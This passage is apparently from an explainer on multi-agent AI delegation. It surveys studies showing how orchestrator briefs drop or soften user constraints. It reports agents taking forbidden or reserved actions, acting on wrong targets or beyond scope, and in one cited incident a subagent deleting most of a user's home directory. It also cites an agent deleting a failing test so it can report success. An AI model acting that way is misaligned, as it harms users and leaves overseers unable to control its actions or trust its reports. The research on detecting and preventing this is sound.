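The authors' names that orchestrators added followed a similar pattern. For older books, 60% to 100% of them were correct, depending on the model and set-up, but for newer books they were all wrong. GPT-5 added authors much less often for newer books, so it seems to have avoided some guesses about unfamiliar titles, but it still added other details.

These percentages cover only the briefs that contained an addition, so a figure of 0% could come from a handful of books. They also cover only the first brief about each book, and an orchestrator could send another. GPT-5 still got 60% of the newer books right under forced delegation, which means that many briefs named no type of work, many subagents succeeded despite being given the wrong type, or later briefs corrected the error. The study checked its automated judgement of repeated searches against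 human readers, but it reports no such check for the automated judgement that identified added details.

The wording of the questions was part of the cause. The study's sample question asks for the release year of "each of the following" and lists titles without identifying them as books. A model that recognizes *Little Fires Everywhere* as a novel can be fairly sure that a list including it is a list of books, but five titles from 2026 provide much less evidence. The orchestrators' instructions also required each brief to be self-contained, which encourages a model to fill in whatever the question left unspecified.

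It is therefore debatable whether the song brief is a handoff loss. If the other titles showed that the user meant books, the orchestrator had the requirement and failed to pass it on. If they did not, the failure began as an elicitation gap, and the brief made it worse by stating a guess as a fact. A brief that said "a work called *The Night We Met*, type unknown" would have left the subagent free to find the novel. Delegation reduced accuracy after the cutoff much less on the Nobel questions, where the prize and the year leave little to guess, than on the book questions.

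*LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (Abe, Takeoka and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar problem when language models add terms to a search query before the search engine runs it. In one test on web searches, keywords written by Llama 3 8B improved the ranking of results by 1.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model knew the answer to the query, and worsened it by 1.6 points when it did not. Plain paraphrases did no harm when the model did not know the answer. When a query had several meanings, the added terms helped find documents about the popular meanings but not the less popular ones. This could explain why GPT-5 chose a well-known song over a new novel.

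Evidence from other agent systems suggests that the problem occurs more widely. *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (2026) lists it as "entity grounding failure", a category of planning error that covers plans that replace the people, places or objects in a request or invent new ones. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest fault in each of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In ten of them, a manager agent had given its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. All ten came from one system, CaptainAgent, and made up about a sixth of its 59 failed runs in the sample. In some of these runs, a later check approved a solution to the wrong task. Claude labelled the runs without a human check. The sample contained only failures, so it cannot show how often managers change a task overall.

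### Why a single agent recovers more easily

Single agents also guessed wrong. In the study's Books dataset, every time Claude added a type of work to its first search for a newer book, the type was wrong, yet as a single agent it got 90% of the newer books right. It may have added a type to only a few searches, but a wrong word in a search query does less damage than a wrong word in a brief.

A single agent that searches for *The Calamity Club* as a film still has the user's question in its context. When the results describe a novel, it can check the question, find that the user never mentioned a film, and search again. The subagent can't make this check because it has only the orchestrator's brief, which describes a film. A page about a novel therefore looks like a result for a different work with the same name. The orchestrator has the question but receives only the answer "1913", without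 the three search results that pointed to the novel, so it can't compare them with the question either.

The subagent could still mention that the title seems to belong to a novel, but models often fail to make such corrections in the middle of a task. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine task with a required output format and an instruction to avoid extra comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99% of the claims when they stood alone, but went along with 31% of those same claims inside the task. GPT-5.1 went along with 90%. A brief that says "return only the year" puts a subagent in a similar position. The comparison is indirect, though, because the study did not test subagents and its models already knew the right answer, while the subagent in the *Calamity Club* case could have learned it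 only from its search results.

Having the question and the evidence in one context makes recovery possible but does not ensure it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that more than half of single search agents' queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from retrieved material. When a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. Wang and colleagues found much the same in multi-agent systems. In 68 of their 95 failed runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run ended, but in 60 of those 68 no agent acted on it.

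### What the orchestrator does not hear back

Information also gets lost on the way back to the orchestrator. Websites often refuse automated visitors and return an error instead of the page. In the Bochum study, this happened on 13% of page visits by single agents, 17% under forced delegation and 20% under optional delegation. Single agents still answered about 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. When a page opened but had no readable text, the shares answered correctly were 60%, 50% and 45%, respectively.

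An agent working alone sees when a source fails and can try another, but an orchestrator learns of the failure only if its subagent reports it. In one case, an orchestrator told its subagent to take a growth figure from the World Bank's website, which blocked the visit. The subagent didn't report the block, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into it. The instruction to use that website had made things worse because it tied the subagent to a source it couldn't open.

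The 73% and 54% figures are not strictly comparable, because each set-up ran into errors on a different set of items, and the items with errors under delegation may have been harder. Still, the gap of about 20 points is roughly twice the average gap after the cutoff, as one would expect if unreported errors were part of the cause.

Orchestrators also had trouble judging the answers they received. GPT-OSS, for example, rejected the correct publication year for *A Gathering of Shadows*, 2016, because it dated the book to 2022. Orchestrators questioned or rejected only about 3% of all answers, and 0.2% to 0.3% of the correct ones, so most of their objections were to wrong answers.

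More often, orchestrators delegated the same task again, but they repeated correctly answered tasks about as often as tasks overall. After the cutoff, they repeated 8.6% of all tasks and 8.8% of those that a subagent had already answered correctly. Before the cutoff, the figures were 6.6% and 6.4%. An orchestrator that receives only a number has little basis for deciding which answers to recheck. GPT-5 repeated up to 54% of its tasks on the older economic-growth questions. Nearly all its final answers to them were correct, so much of this repetition was probably unnecessary.

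### The remedies tried

Stojanovska and colleagues tested two changes to the agents' instructions. One told subagents to report every page they could not open, with its address. On the newer economic-growth questions, it had opposite effects on the two models they tried:

| Model and set-up | Original instructions | With failure reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, optional delegation | 0.43 | 0.51 |
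| GPT-5, forced delegation | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| GPT-OSS, optional delegation | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS, forced delegation | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Even with the reports, GPT-5 remained far below its single-agent score of 0.89. Each figure comes from only 30 questions. Three of the four new scores are within the margin of error of the original score, and the fourth is just outside it, so the reports may have made no difference to either model.

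The other instruction told agents not to repeat a search in different words. Such repeats were more common under delegation, mainly because of GPT-5. The instruction had almost no effect. Among consecutive searches about the same book, the share of repeats fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen and rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5.

Neither instruction dealt with wrong guesses in briefs. Stojanovska and colleagues doubt that a ban on guessing would work, because some guesses help. When an orchestrator correctly named Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, the subagent found the right book more easily. They also considered sending the orchestrator everything the subagent had seen, but this would fill up the context that delegation is meant to keep short. They did not test a brief that includes the user's words alongside the orchestrator's version, which could keep the useful guesses and help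 the subagent notice the wrong ones. Without that test, the study cannot show how much of the lost accuracy came from altered briefs rather than other causes, such as the limit of two searches per subagent call.

### How far the results apply

All the questions could be answered with short, independent facts. Stojanovska and colleagues take the failures as a warning about harder work, where the parts depend on one another and a wrong guess could spread further. But delegation also has less chance to help with easy questions. Looking up five release years takes up little of a model's context, so the single agent was barely affected by the clutter that delegation is supposed to prevent. Delegation might help more in a week-long research project, even if the briefs contained just as many wrong guesses.

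Using the same model as orchestrator and subagent may have made wrong guesses harder to catch. If GPT-5's training data doesn't include a 2026 novel, neither the orchestrator writing the brief nor the subagent reading it will recognise the title. A subagent with more recent training data might recognise it and point out the mistake. The study did not test mixed pairs because there would have been too many combinations.

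The orchestrators could not search, so they had no way to check a guess before putting it in a brief. A system can still do well with this restriction. The orchestrator in *ArcticSwarm* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2026) never searches either, but the system scored 88.3% with GPT-5 and 80.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 830 difficult search questions. Published scores for the same models were 72.9% and 67.2%. The system can use up to 16 subagents on one question, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

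ArcticSwarm also returns much more information to the orchestrator. Its subagents post their findings on a shared board with the evidence and sources, and other agents check a proposed answer against each condition in the question before the system accepts it. If a check fails, the search can start again. In tests with a smaller model, Qwen 3.5-27B, accuracy fell by 5.9 points without these checks. In some search tasks, subagents were supposed to work without knowing what other agents had found, but in 14.8% of these tasks the orchestrator's instructions still named a candidate answer from the board.

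Newer models have since replaced the four in the Bochum study. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested delegation on office-style tasks and found that it still lowered the success rates of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, though it raised those of most open-weight models. The tests did not count altered briefs, so nobody yet knows whether newer orchestrators make fewer wrong guesses. But every model has a knowledge cutoff, and people often use web search to look up things newer than that cutoff. The charity insists on sources from 2026, so its request falls in that category. A supplier may have launched a pump this year under a name that the orchestrator associates with something else.

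## Requirements that arrive but no longer bind

A condition can reach a subagent but no longer read as binding. Suppose the orchestrator writes to the pump researchers, "The charity hasn't cleared any contact with suppliers yet, but the comparison is due on Friday." The sentence is true, and a search of the brief for "contact" would find it. But the charity banned contact, and this wording makes the ban sound like a pending approval, which the subagent may weigh against the deadline. If the subagent emails supplier A for a quote, the failure is still a handoff loss, because no brief said that contact was prohibited.

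### Mentioned but not binding

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties of a handoff. *Semantic availability* means that the next agent can still find the information. *Operational preservation* means that the information still restricts what that agent may do. In the paper's main example, a company wants to share a redacted summary about a vendor before a deadline. A reviewing agent notices that the security review has not approved this and marks the missing approval as a reason to stop. The agent that writes the handoff calls the approval a formality to complete later. The last agent acknowledges that approval is missing but asks to send the summary anyway.

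Sun and colleagues describe such a condition by four parts:

| Part | In the reviewer's finding | In the handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Do not send the summary | Do not hold up the deadline |
| Unresolved prerequisite | The security review has to approve external sharing | Still mentioned, as a formality |
| Responsible authority | The security reviewers | Nobody named |
| Fallback | Request approval | None; the instruction is to send |

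The four-part scheme suits conditions that somebody can lift. The charity's ban on contact is simpler because no approval would end it. It has a stop status, but the charity gave no fallback, so the orchestrator would have to add one, such as "use published prices and mark any gaps". A requirement like "prices in euros" doesn't fit the scheme at all.

### Five ways to weaken a condition

Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. Each episode put a synthetic office task, such as exporting customer data or changing an audit log, through three stages. A reviewer with the full record identified the blocking condition, a second model call wrote the handoff, and an executor that could not see the full policy or the approval record chose from a fixed list of actions. The reviewer identified the condition correctly in every episode, and the permissions never changed, so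 the experimenters could trace differences in the outcome to the handoff.

In the control episodes, the handoff carried the whole condition. In the others, the model wrote it under one of five kinds of pressure:

- *Ownership deferral* leaves the open approval for someone downstream, without making it a named person's duty. In one case, a memory note ended up looking like authorization.
- *Compression* shortens the handoff. One summary left out that an approval for one ticket did not carry over to a copy of it.
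- *Plan assimilation* puts a plan or deadline ahead of the condition, which then reads as an adjustment to work already under way.
- *Convergence* repeats that everyone agrees or that the risk is low, until an objection looks like a leftover doubt.
- *Precedent substitution* brings in a similar earlier case, and the old approval takes the place of the missing one.

The table gives the main results. "Forbidden actions" are requests by the executor, since no real systems were involved.

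| Handoff | Episodes | Conditions weakened | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer (all controls) | 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Ownership deferral | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Precedent substitution | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Convergence, consensus framing | 120 | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Convergence, repeated low-risk framing | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Plan assimilation, deadline version | 120 | 34.2% | 28.3% |
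| Plan assimilation, multi-stage version | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Multihop compression | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compression that keeps a fixed set of fields | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |

Sun and colleagues counted a condition as "weakened" if the handoff softened its wording or dropped parts of it. Under multihop compression, the prerequisite itself disappeared or weakened in 73.6% of handoffs, so much of the 97.2% is closer to omission than to softer wording.

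### Why damage and harm come apart

Multihop compression damaged nearly every handoff, yet it led to about half as many forbidden actions as ownership deferral. The likely reason is that ownership deferral can leave the executor with something that resembles permission in place of the condition, while a compressed handoff may omit the owner and fallback without giving the executor a reason to go ahead. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

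The study compared several degrees of compression, with 48 episodes each. A light summary weakened 25% of conditions but caused no forbidden actions, so a test that checked only final actions would have missed the weakening. Three heavier methods weakened every condition, but the executors chose forbidden actions in only some of the episodes (54.2%, 83.3% and 79.2%).

A missing condition also does no harm if the agent has no means of breaking it. A pump researcher with no way to send email can't contact a supplier, even if the orchestrator words the ban badly. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested this with single agents on long tasks. When the harness replaced an agent's history with a summary that left out the prohibitions, and the simulated environment offered a tool for the forbidden action, agents broke the rules in 55% of runs. Without the tool, they never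 did. In ten further kinds of task, the rate was 62% with the prohibitions missing and the tool available, and it fell to zero when the experimenters restored the prohibitions and left the tool in place.

The executor's own caution matters as well. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, gave teams of agents 600 office tasks in which the user reserved some actions for later approval. An agent might have to draft a referral letter, for instance, while a tool for faxing it was also available. Unlike Sun and colleagues, they used real delegation, with one to three levels of supervisors above the agents that did the work, and put no special pressure on the wording. They measured separately whether the constraint reached the acting agent intact and whether an agent took a reserved action. These are averages over their four supervisor-led structures:

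| Team | Constraint weakened or missing | Reserved action taken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol throughout | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| Sol as lead, GPT-5.4 Nano as executors | 50.9% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano throughout | 1.7% | 9.4% |

As the lead, Sol lost the constraint in nearly half the tasks, but when Sol was also the executor, it rarely overstepped anyway. With the same lead and a weaker executor, the lost constraints led to violations. Many companies would choose this combination to save money, and testing Sol alone would not reveal the problem.

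The last row is harder to explain. The all-Nano team took reserved actions in 9.4% of tasks, although the constraint was weakened or missing in only 1.7%. Most of these violations happened when the constraint had apparently arrived intact, which would make them implementation errors. Qwen3.7 Plus shows the same pattern more strongly. With three levels of supervisors, it took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks but lost the constraint in 1.3%. Yet a single Nano or Qwen agent working from the user's request took reserved actions in at most 0.3% of tasks.

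Something about delegation made these models less careful even when the wording of a constraint survived. The language model that judged the handoffs may have overlooked subtle softening, but it missed only about one in six of the losses that human raters found, which is too few to account for the gap unless the raters missed many too. A restated constraint may also have less effect on a model than the user's own sentence. Or the teams may have overstepped more because they did more, since deeper hierarchies made more tool calls and finished more of the required work.

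### Repairing the handoff or checking the action

Sun and colleagues tested two kinds of remedy on the same 64 handoffs, nearly all damaged. Two executor set-ups worked from each handoff, for 128 runs per test. With the handoffs unchanged, executors recognized the condition as blocking in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. When the experimenters inserted all four parts, recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to zero.

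To find out which part mattered most, they left out one part at a time. In a separate test with newly written handoffs, they added one part at a time, with 64 runs for each.

| Part | Forbidden actions when only this part was added | Forbidden actions when only this part was left out | Recognition when only this part was left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop status | 0% | 7.0% | 40.6% |
| Prerequisite | 73.4% | 0% | 90.6% |
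| Authority | 21.9% | 0% | 92.2% |
| Fallback | 10.9% | 0% | 91.4% |

Restoring the stop status had the largest effect, reducing forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero on its own. Restoring only the prerequisite barely helped, and executors usually went ahead even though they knew exactly which approval was missing. The authority and the fallback helped a good deal, perhaps because an agent that knows whom to ask, or what else it may do, has an alternative to the forbidden action.

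However, the repairs changed more than a sentence of text. The experimenters also updated the status fields in the handoff, and when they inserted the fallback, they replaced the recommended action, so an executor that had previously read "send the summary" might now read "request approval". The fall from 85.2% to zero therefore reflects the combined effect of these changes, and the wording of the condition alone might achieve less.

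The other remedy changed how the executor used the handoffs, not the handoffs themselves. Telling the executor to check for visible authorization before acting reduced forbidden actions to 1.6% (two of 128 runs). Stricter versions, including a simulated permission lookup and an instruction to ask a human, reduced them to zero. But 95.3% of the handoffs remained as damaged as before.

That matters when more than one agent uses the same text. If a pump researcher checks for permission before sending an email, the check prevents only that email. A second agent that hasn't been told to check might read the same note a day later and plan a visit to the supplier. Sun and colleagues raised the question of reuse but did not test it.

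### An experiment built to weaken conditions

These experiments show what can happen, but their rates are little guide to how often it happens in practice, because Sun and colleagues wrote the tasks and chose framings that they expected to weaken the conditions. A real orchestrator may face deadline pressure, but not in every request, and nobody has measured how often an ordinary brief defers ownership or cites a precedent.

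The result was also partly due to the executor's instructions, which were to treat the handoff as authoritative, choose a safe fallback if it found an explicit blocker, and treat caveats as non-blocking. An executor that read "approval is a formality" and went ahead was therefore following its instructions. The same instructions help explain why the stop status had such a large effect and why direct transfer produced no failures. A more cautious executor would probably have stopped more often.

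The name "multihop" also overstates the compression test, because the model wrote a simulated sequence of stages and the final handoff in a single response, without a chain of separate agents. Sun and colleagues also ran small tests in two real agent frameworks, AutoGen and LangGraph, with eight episodes per condition. Ownership deferral weakened six of eight conditions in one and five of eight in the other. This agrees with the main result, but the sample is too small to estimate a rate.

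The models differed widely. Across the whole experiment, including controls, DeepSeek V4 Pro in thinking mode weakened 64.8% of conditions and chose a forbidden action in 58.3% of episodes. GPT-5.4-mini weakened 22.7% of conditions and never chose a forbidden action. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5.4 without thinking weakened 2.9% and also never chose a forbidden action.

The measurement of weakening is fairly reliable. It relied partly on status judgements by the model that wrote the handoff, which might have been wrong, but five other models also judged 240 handoffs without knowing how they were produced. Their majority verdict matched the original scoring in 93% of cases on whether the condition still restricted action, but in only 65% on whether the responsible authority was still present.

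### Softer wording in other experiments

Softened conditions also failed in *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), where the agents had no rule about ignoring caveats. The researchers studied private facts that come with a limit on who may learn them, such as an appointment with an immigration lawyer. They gave the fact to a downstream agent with limits of five different strengths and counted how many of 48 outputs revealed it.

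| Limit attached to the fact | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 |
| The fact is confidential | 2 | 2 |
| Do not disclose the fact | 2 | 2 |

The large drop comes between the second and third rows, where the wording is still polite but names the thing to avoid. This suggests that vagueness weakens a requirement more than a soft tone does. "Please avoid contacting the suppliers" might protect the charity almost as well as a flat ban, while "be sensitive about supplier relations" might hardly protect it.

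Wang and colleagues also measured how well such limits survive summarizing, on a scale from 0 (all missing) to 1 (all intact). Without a tight length cap, GPT-5-mini scored 0.95 for the limits and 0.99 for the facts the next agent needed. When it had to fit the handoff into 25 words, its score for the limits fell to 0.69, while its score for the facts stayed at nearly 1. The source conversations averaged only 29 words, so an orchestrator that condenses an hour of discussion into a paragraph has far more to cut.

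Models may lose limits because they treat them as background and cut them first, as the orchestrators on AppSci-Bench seemed to do with the field name `file_data`. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing the label on the limits from "context" to "instructions". The change raised survival in some tests and lowered it in others, by about 0.07 at most. Orchestrators may still treat some limits as background, but relabeling them does not reliably prevent the loss.

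A rule can reach an agent word for word and still fail to bind if the fact that triggers it gets lost. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, gave every agent in a simulated bank the full policy manual. A rule might require an agent to freeze an account after a possible match with a sanctions list, but the agent that found the match was not always the one that had to act. When facts had to cross two handoffs, an orchestrator with subagents lost 22 of 26 relevant facts on Qwen2.5-32B and 1 of 18 on GPT-4.1-mini, while a single agent lost none.

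Some of the lost facts were reasons for caution, and others were reasons for less caution. In one set of cases, a customer shared a name with a politically exposed person but had a different date of birth and nationality. When the report left out these differences, the deciding agent escalated a harmless case. The models are old and succeeded at the whole task within policy in only 8 of 596 episodes, so the exact rates mean little for current systems.

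### Several handoffs in a row

Small losses should add up along a chain of handoffs, as they do across several briefs. If each handoff loses 3% of the user's intent, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts the total loss at about 14% after five handoffs and 26% after ten. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves a similar result for chains that only pass a signal along. Each step multiplies the remaining signal by the same factor, so the signal can only shrink unless an agent adds new evidence.

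In Xu and colleagues' tests, more than 70% of constraint losses occurred at the first handoff, even in teams with three levels of supervisors. If all three handoffs were equally risky, the first would account for only about a third. The lead agent turns the user's request into a task for another agent, while later agents mostly pass on an existing task.

A strong model can pass on a short brief almost perfectly. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) sent short work briefs, each with twelve facts, through six handoffs and told each agent to reissue the complete brief. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every format tested, and most of the loss came at the first step. With a plain instruction to include every fact and keep names and numbers verbatim, all the facts survived. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 61% to 82% survived, depending on the format.

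This seems to conflict with the StuLife experiment, in which agents lost instructions they were supposed to copy verbatim. But those agents ran on a small model and had a long job, while Zeng's had short texts and little to do except pass them on. Zeng also measured availability by asking another model closed questions about each message, so a prohibition that had turned into a preference might still have produced the right answer.

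An extra step does more harm when the agent has to shorten the text. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added an agent that compressed each handoff to at most 120 words. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the number of decisions that broke a requirement rose from 30 to 36 out of 48 when handoffs were free text, but stayed at 27 when they were in a structured format. Most of the failures also occurred without the extra step, and handoff loss does not explain all of them. Even with a perfect list of requirements and a chance to correct its first attempt, the model failed to produce an acceptable decision in 19 of 48 tasks.

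Losses can build up when each agent summarizes the previous agent's summary. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had agents play small games with hidden rules. One agent played eight rounds and remembered everything, while in a chain of eight agents, each played one round and left a 300-character note for the next. Each note had room for all the rules, but after eight rounds the chain had learned only about as much as the single agent had after four.

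Liu then let each writer read the full record of earlier rounds and kept the 300-character limit. On the ten games with the largest losses, this recovered 70% to 82% of the difference for the two strongest models tested. Shortening once had therefore done less damage than shortening repeatedly. The figures don't carry over directly to the charity, because it has stated its conditions, while Liu's agents had to work out the rules themselves. But the same precaution makes sense when an agent starts a second subagent to look up pump prices. The agent should take the conditions from the charity's own request if it can, since they may already be weaker in the brief it was given.

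### The constraint-drift argument

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, treat weakened handoffs as part of a wider problem. They define *constraint drift* as the loss of a safety constraint's operational force during a run. A constraint has this force if it is available when an agent acts, tied to the authority under which the agent acts, and possible to check against the action's effects. People must also be able to reconstruct afterwards why the system allowed the action. Li and colleagues describe five overlapping forms, with examples from coding:

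- *Memory drift:* a ban on deleting files outside one folder becomes "clean up irrelevant files" in a summary.
- *Authority drift:* permission to inspect a system becomes permission to change it.
- *Information-flow drift:* a secret key ends up in a message between agents.
- *Accountability drift:* the log records a deletion but not who authorized it.
- *Utility-induced drift:* an agent deletes a failing test so that it can report success.

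They argue that a safe final answer can hide any of these, because the violation happens in the steps before it. They propose storing critical constraints outside the conversation and checking each important action against them. One objection is that an instruction such as "be careful with this data" can't become a precise rule. They reply that only constraints that decide whether a critical action may go ahead need an exact form, and that people can handle the rest.

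Li and colleagues' evidence covers a small part of the argument. They replayed 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy leaks. Filtering final answers cut leaks in those answers from 27.2% of runs to 2.9%, but private information still appeared in messages between agents in 68.8% of runs. Checking those messages would have cut that figure to 3.3%. This supports the claim that final answers can look safe when the run was not. But the replay counted leaks and did not test delegation or track whether a constraint had weakened before a leak. The agents also could not react to the checks because the runs had already happened.

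Real incidents can be just as hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which a user asked a Codex agent to clean up a single project directory and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. This looks like authority drift, but their account does not include the subagent's brief, so the orchestrator may have dropped the limit to one directory, or the subagent may have received it and ignored it.

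Unlike the replay, Xu and colleagues' own experiments tested delegation, and they confirm that constraints can weaken without an attacker or a malicious agent. Most of the constraints that failed to reach the acting agent intact weakened or disappeared the first time an agent put the user's request into its own words, not gradually over a long run. This suggests that "drift" is a slightly misleading word for what happens in delegation.

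## What a subagent does with an incomplete brief

Suppose the orchestrator gives one of the pump researchers this brief: "List the prices of supplier A's off-grid pumps in euros, using sources from 2026. Do not contact the supplier." The charity also wanted prices to include delivery, but the orchestrator left that out. The subagent opens the supplier's price list, finds a solar pump at €1,450 and reports that figure. The supplier lists the additional €310 delivery charge on a separate page, which the subagent has no reason to open. It has followed every instruction in its brief, so it reports that the task is complete.

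### Why nothing looks wrong

The orchestrator could have written the same brief for a charity that wanted prices without delivery. A subagent that sees only the brief can't tell the two requests apart, so it fills the gap with a default, here the list price, which is wrong for the charity that wants delivery included. The subagent also can't ask about delivery only when it matters, because if it asks in response to this brief, it will also ask when the charity doesn't care.

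A missing limit is harder to notice than other gaps in a brief. If a brief named a supplier but gave no task, the subagent would have nothing to produce, and if it pointed to a missing file, the subagent would get an error message. A missing limit causes neither problem, and it usually makes the job easier to finish because a limit rules out some ways of doing it.

The material a subagent works with sometimes hints at a requirement missing from its brief. If a price list is marked "excluding delivery", a careful subagent might mention this in its report, but only if it recognises that the exclusion could matter to a user whose request it has never seen.

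### Tasks with missing goals, inputs and constraints

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, measured how agents respond to different kinds of gap. They adapted 48 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or setting folder permissions, from two existing benchmarks and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete. In each of the other six, one kind of information was ambiguous or missing: the goal, the inputs (which files, sources or tools to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do or open). Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, or 20,160 runs in total.

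Scoring always used the full version, so an agent could break a rule that nobody had given it. A run was complete if the agent produced the required result and took the required steps, and compliant if the agent did nothing the full version prohibited.

| Version of the task | Complete | Compliant | Both | Agent asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
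| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Inputs ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Inputs missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

When the goal was missing, most agents failed to finish, which an orchestrator would probably notice. Agents that weren't given the constraints finished as often as those with full information, but every completed run broke at least one constraint. When a constraint was ambiguous rather than missing, nearly half of the runs complied.

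An orchestrator that receives only the finished work may not be able to tell that a subagent broke a rule. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a report on website traffic in twelve runs, six with full information and six with ambiguous constraints. All twelve reports were byte-for-byte identical, but the agent had broken the access rules in five of the runs.

The 4.7% figure exaggerates the effect of leaving a rule out, because Huang and colleagues sometimes changed more than the rule. The full version of the meeting task prohibits opening certain protected files and describes them as unnecessary. The version without constraints drops the prohibition, describes the files more invitingly, and tells the agent to use any "readiness or validation material that appears useful", so an agent that opens them is following a suggestion. A pump researcher whose brief left out the ban on contact would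 not be encouraged to email a supplier, so it might break the missing rule less often.

### How much the questions would have helped

Nobody answered the agents' questions in these tests, so Huang and colleagues estimated what an answer would have achieved. Whenever an agent asked something, they replaced the result of that run with the average result of the same model and harness on the full version of the task. The estimated gain in success is the average over all runs of

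C × (F − J)

where C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it did not, J is 1 if the run was both complete and compliant and 0 otherwise, and F is the success rate with full information.

When constraints were missing, agents asked in 4.9% of runs. None of those runs had succeeded, and their average F was 64.8%, so the gain is 0.049 × 0.648, or about 3.2 percentage points. For missing goals, the gain is 24.1 points, which would raise success from 12.5% to 36.6%.

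The gain was small for constraints because agents rarely asked about the missing constraints. By the same method, if every agent had asked, success would have risen from zero to 76.5%, the rate with full information.

Even the 3.2 points may be too high. The estimate assumes that each agent would have received a complete answer, and it doesn't account for any rule the agent broke before asking. The count also includes any question related to the task, so some of the 4.9% may have asked about something other than the missing constraint.

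### Acting on the wrong thing

A wrong default in a price comparison produces a wrong number, but one made by an agent that manages live software can cause irreversible damage. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied this risk with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 families of operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a code repository or silencing an alert. They based each family on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool.

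For every family, they kept the environment and the correct action fixed and varied the instruction in three ways:

- *Intent clarity* (four levels) is how plainly the user states what to do.
- *Target certainty* (four levels) is how precisely the user identifies the thing to act on. At one end is a full, unique name, and at the other a phrase like "the old one" that fits several candidates.
- *Blast radius* (two levels) is how far a mistake would spread, from a contained development system to a shared or live one.

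This gives 32 instructions per family and 2,208 in all. The agents ran in isolated containers and could act without asking for confirmation. The scoring software compared the state of the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong thing or done more than the task required, for instance by deleting too much.

| Harness and model | Correct action only | Wrong target | Beyond scope | Either error | Asked a question |
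|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

These are shares of all runs. Ji and colleagues' headline figure is that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed a boundary, but it covers only the runs in which the agent acted, a restriction their abstract doesn't mention.

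Target certainty mattered most. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share with only the correct action fell from 67.9% when the instruction fully named the target to 8.6% when it was vaguest about the target. The share fell from 50.9% to 29.4% as the intent became less clear. Blast radius barely affected how often agents acted or how well. Even when the target was fully named, agents went beyond the necessary scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted, so not every error came from a gap in the instruction.

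Agents also asked more often when the target was less certain, but not when a mistake could do more damage. Ji and colleagues suggest that an uncertain target gives the agent something definite to ask. For example, an agent that sees three old branches can ask which one the user means. This may also explain why agents in Huang and colleagues' tests so rarely asked about missing constraints. A subagent researching pumps can ask which of two similarly named models is meant, but nothing prompts it to ask about the delivery condition if it doesn't know there is one.

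The agent that asked questions more often was no more accurate when it acted. Claude Code with Haiku asked in 44.5% of runs and DeepSeek in 1.7%, but both made an error in about 56% of the runs in which they acted. Haiku caused less damage because it acted less often, and it completed fewer tasks correctly. The comparison is loose because the two set-ups used different models and harnesses.

### When the instructions come from an orchestrator

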